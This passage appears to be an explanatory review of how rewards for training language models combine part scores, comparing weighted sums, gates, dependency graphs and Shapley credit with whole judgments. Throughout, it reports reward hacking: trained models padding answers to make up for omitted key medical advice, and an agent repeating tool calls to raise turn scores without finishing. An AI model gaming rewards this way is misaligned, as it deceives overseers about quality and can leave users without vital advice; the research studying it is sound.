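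The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how the changes affected the weighted sum. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it. A model that struggles to make the right recommendation could therefore easily make up the lost points by mentioning other relevant items.

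Still, most of the decline must have had some cause other than the sum. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single score for the whole list recovered slightly more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss that remained under its grouped method to the adding that still takes place between groups. But the single score involved no adding and still left the model 17 points below where it started.

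The appropriateness scores also aren't overall judgments by people. Physicians wrote the criteria, but an AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them, and these scores too are sums of the results on each criterion. The model agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65).

Two AI judges also compared the answers without any criteria. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they picked a winner. In science, one preferred it 1% of the time and the other 90%. Whether training on the sum seems to have made the science answers worse therefore depends on which judge is used.

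### Three causes that look alike

Reward can rise while quality falls because the aggregation rule is wrong, because nobody scored one of the parts, or because the scores for the parts are wrong. The fever question can illustrate all three causes.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aggregation rule | The answer leaves out the emergency advice and makes up the points with tips | Keep the part scores and combine them differently |
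| Missing part | The emergency advice is buried in pages of text, and no criterion covers this | Add the missing criterion |
| Wrong part score | The judge accepts "see a doctor if you're worried" as emergency advice | Have a better judge check the same criteria |

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished errors in scoring the parts from parts missing from the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three leading AI models check the results. When the weak judge scored medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrong credits, the judge accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

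A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three AI models compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained by the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.1 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

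Mahmoud and colleagues think missing parts are the likely reason. In the rubrics they examined, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only about 9% went to criteria that depend on verified correctness or on avoiding something undesirable. It's easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't add the missing criteria and retrain.

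*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation and blames the sum, but both explanations can be true. Its results suggest that the sum caused roughly a third of the damage in medicine, and missing criteria could have caused much of the rest. A formula for combining criteria can't penalize buried advice if none of the criteria cover it. This limits what *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* can achieve by changing only the formula.

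Errors caused by uneven scoring scales can also look like errors caused by a wrong aggregation rule. Fan and colleagues found that an equally weighted sum of criteria ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the differences in scale favoured the better response, but only 86% when they favoured the worse one. A sum was the right rule in that study, since it defined quality as the number of criteria met.

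No people gave overall judgments in these rubric experiments. The experiments show that training on a sum can make it diverge from an AI judge's overall opinion, which may have its own halo effects. The part scores came from rubrics or from labels on individual steps. Nobody in these studies fitted a sum to people's overall judgments and then trained a model on it, so that part of the argument still relies on reasoning and made-up examples like the fever question.

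### When part scores help

Training may still improve a model even if the reward diverges from people's approval. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points for writing tasks, and both AI judges almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The paper doesn't establish why, but one possible reason it gives is that a model can work extra material into a piece of writing instead of adding it at the end.

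Part scores can also help early in training and do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an AI agent to edit film trailers, a job that can take more than 60 turns. One version was rewarded only for the finished edit. A second also received a score from an AI judge for each turn. A third started with the same scores as the second, but the researchers reduced their weight to zero partway through training.

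| Reward | Overall score | Score on the longest task | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, then finished edit only | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With turn scores throughout, the agent kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it used up its allowance. Its turn scores kept rising while its finished edits got worse. Each turn's score counted only for that turn, so extra turns didn't add to a total as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Inspecting the footage again can be a sensible choice at any given turn, but an agent that always does so never delivers the trailer.

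On the longest task, turn scores still helped when the researchers kept them on throughout training, and helped more when they phased them out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent learned useful habits from the scores early on but later overused them. A developer could reasonably use part scores this way, to teach a model how to begin a long task before judging it by the result. The scores for the finished edits also came partly from AI judges, so this experiment doesn't show what human viewers would prefer.

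### When the fit is perfect

A reward model that predicted every overall judgment perfectly would avoid the errors of a sum, but it would learn whatever mistakes raters make. Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday planner trained on customers' star ratings. Suppose one five-day holiday gives a customer 7 points of enjoyment every day, and another gives 5 points on each of the first four days and 9 on the last. The first has the higher total, 35 against 29. If the customer rates holidays by their peak and end, the first gets 7 and the second gets 9. A planner that predicts these ratings perfectly will choose the second holiday, even though the customer enjoys it less in total.

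A learner could pick up raters' preferences for confident answers and longer legal memos in the same way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions whole-response reward models' bias toward length and style as one reason developers turned to rubrics.

This failure would be harder to detect than the errors of a sum. If a sum rewards filler, a developer can find out by showing the answers to raters, who will mark them down. But if the reward model has learned the raters' weakness for a confident tone or a polished ending, the same raters will approve of the answers, so this check won't reveal the problem.

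## Whether to copy the whole judgment or replace it with a combination of parts

If people's overall judgments aren't sums of their judgments of the parts, a developer can train a reward model on the overall judgments and accept whatever rule people use. Alternatively, the developer can score the parts and choose a rule for combining them, hoping it is fairer or more accurate than the raters. Which is better depends largely on whether the departures from a sum are mistakes or reflect something people value.

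One way to find out is to ask whether raters would stand by a judgment after seeing how they reached it. A doctor who rejects an otherwise excellent answer over one dangerous instruction would almost certainly reject it again after reviewing it line by line. A rater who approved the same answer because they hadn't noticed the instruction would change their mind. This test can fail because people can be argued out of sound judgments they can't explain. But it's more informative than training raters to add up scores for the parts, which makes their judgments fit the formula without showing that the formula is right.

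### The case for replacing the judgment

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argue for preferring a sum to people's own overall judgments. They distinguish instant utility, how good or bad a person feels at one moment, from remembered utility, the person's later judgment of the whole episode. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient forgets the shock by the next morning and so has no preference between the toasters, although one is worse.

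People with normal memories make milder mistakes of the same kind, like the students who chose the longer trial in cold water. Kahneman and colleagues therefore propose judging an episode by its total utility, the sum of instant utility over time. When someone points out how long an episode lasted, people agree that its length matters, so they don't endorse neglecting it on reflection.

People who only observe an experience also seem to make the mistake of neglecting how long it lasted. In one colonoscopy study, the doctors who performed the procedures said whether each patient should have had more anaesthetic. Their answers correlated only 0.05 with the length of the procedure. An expert who watches an AI agent work for an hour might similarly neglect duration when judging it.

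The argument depends on several assumptions, which *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) examines one by one. The most doubtful are Separability and Time Neutrality. Separability means that a moment contributes the same amount to the total whatever the other moments are like. Time Neutrality means that a moment counts equally whenever it occurs. These assumptions rule out from the start both configural judgments and extra weight for endings, so the theory can't prove that someone who cares about a good ending is mistaken.

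A third assumption, Inclusiveness, requires the rating of each moment to reflect everything relevant, including tiredness from what came before and hope or fear about what comes next. The theory therefore adds up ratings that already take context into account, so it does not support rewarding parts of a response without regard to context.

The theory also requires a true zero between good and bad moments. Without it, we couldn't tell whether an extra moment makes an episode better or worse. Many process reward models lack a true zero, which is how Gao and colleagues' model could earn reward for steps that contained only emojis.

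Kahneman later lost faith in the project. Mitrouchev recounts that he told an interviewer in 2018 that "people don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He had come to think people want to be satisfied with their lives, which depends on what they remember. Even in 1997, the theory covered only cases in which someone had already decided that pleasure and pain were what mattered. That might be true of a conversation someone has for company, but it is rarely true when someone asks a chatbot about their taxes.

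For most chatbot answers, accuracy is a better reason to replace overall judgments. The success of simple formulas in the lens-model studies supports replacing them with a combination of parts when there is an outcome to check, such as whether a treatment works, but not when the goal is to capture the rater's opinion.

Raters also tend to miss factual errors, and they would presumably lower their scores if they learned of one. This is another reason not to copy their overall judgments. It supports checking facts separately, but it doesn't show that the result of the check should be added to the scores for the other parts.

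### The case for copying it

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts are worth together. He called such wholes organic unities. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, Moore thought, and so does mere consciousness, but a person's awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable. On this view, each part keeps its own value and the whole has some further value, positive or negative. For two parts, we can write this as

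$$V(A,B)=v(A)+v(B)+I(A,B)$$

where I is the interaction, the amount that belongs to neither part alone. A developer who insists on a sum of separate values assumes that I is always zero. Moore's principle doesn't show that any particular interaction is valuable. It does mean that we can't dismiss a judgment as an error merely because it isn't a sum.

Gunjal and colleagues include a medical rubric about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total requirement of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the safe dose for the first four hours is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall.

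Suppose an answer does everything right except that it recommends 1,500 units instead of 150. With the weights from the paper's experiments, it loses 1 point out of 5.3 and keeps 81% of the reward. An answer that recommends the safe dose but leaves out the detailed working and the patient's data gets only 74%. Any doctor would prefer the second answer, even after studying the rubric, and this conjunctive preference is rational.

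Coherence, like completeness, is a property of the whole, since two paragraphs can each be accurate and still contradict each other. A rubric can include both as criteria that apply to the whole response, so they are a stronger objection to adding up sentence scores than to adding up criterion scores.

Copying the whole judgment also protects against gaps in the developer's list, such as those Mahmoud and colleagues suspected in their rubrics. Someone who reads the whole answer can object to a fault that the list omits.

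### A proof with one false step

If a proof has nine true steps and one false one, adding up scores for the steps gives it nine-tenths of the credit, while copying a rater's overall impression gives it full credit if the rater misses the false step. A conjunctive rule, which gives credit only if every step is true, avoids both mistakes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, apply such a rule to hard mathematics problems. They split a problem into sub-questions that lead up to the main one, and a sub-answer earns credit only if it and all the earlier ones are correct. With m sub-questions, the reward is

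$$R=\tfrac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Pi_i+\tfrac12\,\Pi_m\,c$$

Here Π_i is 1 if the first i sub-answers are all correct and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the main answer is correct. Suppose a model answers four sub-questions, gets only the third wrong, and still gets the main answer right. It scores 0.25, but would score 0.875 if each correct answer earned credit independently.

With this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 65.9% accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems, compared with 55.8% when trained with rewards for final answers alone. The comparison model was trained without the sub-questions, so the gain could come from the extra guidance rather than the strict rule.

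In a further stage, Liu and colleagues give zero for a wrong final answer and score correct solutions on the quality of their steps. They multiply the share of useful steps by penalties for repetition, errors and other faults. They multiply rather than add because brevity could make up for poor reasoning in a sum, and they limit each penalty because otherwise one kind of fault could wipe out the whole score. Accuracy hardly changed, but solutions became about 16% shorter.

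A false step therefore prevents all later steps from earning credit in the first stage, but only lowers the score in the second. The more lenient rule makes sense for problems with a numerical answer, since a correct answer suggests that the model recovered from its error. The stricter rule is better for proofs because the conclusion is known in advance, so reaching it doesn't suggest that the model recovered.

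### A story with a weak middle

Suppose a reader rates the opening of a story 8, the middle 4, the ending 9 and the whole story 8. The overall rating is one point higher than the average of the parts, which is 7. The extra point is a mistake if the reader had forgotten the dull middle by the time they rated the whole story. But if the slow middle made the ending more powerful, the extra point is what Moore would call the story's value "as a whole".

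An experiment could distinguish these explanations, although the four ratings can't. A researcher would rewrite the middle to make it livelier, leave the ending unchanged, and ask new readers to rate the ending. If its rating fell, the slow middle had been raising it. A developer who rewarded each section separately would lose that benefit, and the model would learn to make every section equally exciting.

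Scoring stories against a fixed list of criteria also has problems. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction, using an AI judge to score its stories against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories didn't consistently win more comparisons with the original model's stories.

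Their alternative uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare complete stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, and the newest always gets half the weight. On one fiction benchmark, the resulting model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the model trained with the fixed rubric. People preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3.

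The reward in this method is still a weighted sum of criteria, so its success doesn't show that adding up aspects is wrong. Motwani and colleagues also changed the kind of judgment and the timing of the criteria. But the judge always compares whole stories, so a slow middle that helps the ending need not count against a story. Copying whole judgments seems the safer default for fiction, because readers' enjoyment is much of its purpose.

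### Advice that ends warmly but is wrong

Copying the whole judgment does worst when advice is wrong and the rater doesn't know it's wrong. The made-up ratings below compare a rater who misses the error with one who knows about it.

| Advice | Ending | Rater who misses the error | Rater who knows |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right | Plain | 7 | 7 |
| Right | Warm | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Plain | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong | Warm | 8 | 1 |

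The uninformed rater's judgments pass the swap test because the rater always adds one point for a warm ending. The informed rater's judgments fail it because warmth improves good advice but makes bad advice worse, since a reassured person is less likely to seek a second opinion. Here the additive judgments are mistaken, so a developer who treated additivity as a sign of careful rating would trust the wrong rater.

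A separate fact-check would correct the worst of the uninformed rater's scores. But if the developer added its result to a score for warmth, the warm, wrong answer would still score higher than the plain, wrong one. The developer needs either a rule that counts warmth only when the advice is right or overall judgments from people who know the subject.

### A whole rating with the criteria in view

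Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when an AI judge read the rubric and gave a single rating. This method is a compromise between the two views because it keeps the list of parts but lets the judge combine them.

The criteria themselves made a large difference. In another of their experiments, a model trained on overall ratings from an AI judge without a rubric scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physicians' marking criteria. When the judge was given a rubric, the model scored 35.9%. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the score (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them), but keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The criteria seem to have helped the judge more than the labels for their importance did.

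Qian, Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weights in *From Structure to Validity* (October 2026). They kept the criteria and the verdict on each one the same, changed how the verdicts were combined, and measured how often the total was higher for the response people preferred. With the basic weighted sum, it was higher about 73% of the time with either of two AI judges. Using other weights, or combining the criteria in groups first, changed this by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points. They conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how the verdicts are combined.

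This is good evidence that developers needn't spend much time adjusting weights. It is weaker evidence about aggregation in general, because every scheme compared was a kind of weighted average, and none let a failed criterion cancel the others. The responses were also already written, whereas a model in training can learn to produce whatever the rule overrates. The gain from better criteria wasn't large either. In a separate test, Qian and colleagues' most careful method of choosing them raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.9%.

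### Gates and graphs

A gate makes a formula conjunctive by setting the reward to zero when an essential part fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026) uses a gate for questions about images. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below half, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. With this rule added to the bicarbonate rubric, the answer with the dangerous dose would get a reward of zero.

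Across three training datasets, models trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded only for correct final answers. The method also used more reliable checks of each criterion, and the main experiments don't test the gate by itself. They therefore show that a model can learn well with a gate, but not that the gate caused the improvement.

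*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026) does isolate the rule for combining criteria. A language model first draws a graph of which criteria depend on which others. If a criterion's prerequisite probably fails, the method reduces the credit for that criterion. For a criterion i with one prerequisite j, the adjusted score is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\,\big[\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda\big]$$

where p_i is the judge's score for the criterion on its own, q̂_j is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. The paper sets λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It sets λ to zero when the criterion applies only if the other one holds. Suppose an answer scores 0.1 for naming the right drug and 0.9 for giving a suitable dose, and the right drug is a strong prerequisite. The dose then earns 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2),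 or about 0.25, instead of 0.9.

The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks after training with three rules. The hard gate uses the same graph but removes all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails.

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Graph with partial credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

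The hard gate did worse than the sum, probably because AI judges make mistakes and a gate magnifies them. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a gate on two criteria would reject about 10% of perfect answers, and a gate on eleven, 43%. In cases that people had labelled, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while the graph with partial credit kept 65%. A gate therefore seems best for a few essential criteria that a judge or program can check reliably, such as a drug dose.

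Much of the graph's advantage came from making the criteria depend on context. When the researchers wrote the prerequisites into the criteria themselves and still added up the results, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to the graph's 73.3. A developer could try this first, since it needs no new formula. For example, the criterion "gives a suitable dose" would become "names the right drug and gives a suitable dose of it".

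People compared 250 pairs of responses and, when they had a preference, chose the graph-trained model's response 73% of the time. They were judging how well the responses seemed to fit the rubric, so this isn't evidence that the advice was correct. The graph also can't represent a rubric in which either of two treatments would be acceptable, because a failed prerequisite can only reduce the credit for another criterion.

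### Dividing a whole score

A developer who wants to keep the whole judgment can still divide it among the parts to help with credit assignment. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. It adds the segments of a response one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each segment a share equal to the average change it makes in the reward model's score.

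Suppose segment A names the right drug and segment B gives the dose. The reward model gives 2 points to A alone, 0 to B alone, and 10 to both together. If we add A first, A contributes 2 and B contributes 8. If we add B first, B contributes 0 and A contributes 10. The averages are 6 for A and 4 for B. In the notation used for Moore's organic unities, with an empty response scoring zero, A's share is

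$$\phi_A=v(A)+\tfrac12\,I(A,B)$$

The interaction is 10 − 2 − 0, or 8 points, and each segment gets half of it. Crediting each segment with the change in score as it is added, from left to right, would give the whole interaction to whichever segment comes later.

The shares add up to the full 10 points, but each segment's share depends on the rest of the response. If A named the wrong drug and scored 1 point with or without the dose, B's share would fall from 4 to zero, even though its wording was the same. Shapley values therefore don't make a judgment additive, because they divide up the interaction separately for each response. A learner that stored 4 as the value of B would misjudge the response with the wrong drug.

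The method also needs a score for every incomplete version of a response. Cao and colleagues create these versions by replacing the missing segments with blank spaces, producing text that a reward model may never have seen in training. A program that checks only the final answer can't usefully score such text. Ten sentences alone give 1,024 versions, so they group words into phrases or sentences and approximate each segment's share.

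Models trained with these shares earned more reward on average than models that received the whole score at the end, with 4.35 versus 1.60 for summaries and 7.31 versus 6.93 for following instructions. Higher reward from the same reward model could partly reflect reward hacking, but separate AI judges also preferred the share-trained models' summaries 61% of the time and their answers to instructions 56%.

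The method keeps each response's total the same, so it changes how quickly a model learns but not which responses score highest. It preserves valuable interactions between parts, such as a drug and its dose, along with any errors in the original judgment. If a reward model has learned from raters to favour wrong advice with a warm ending, the warm ending will receive some of the undeserved points.
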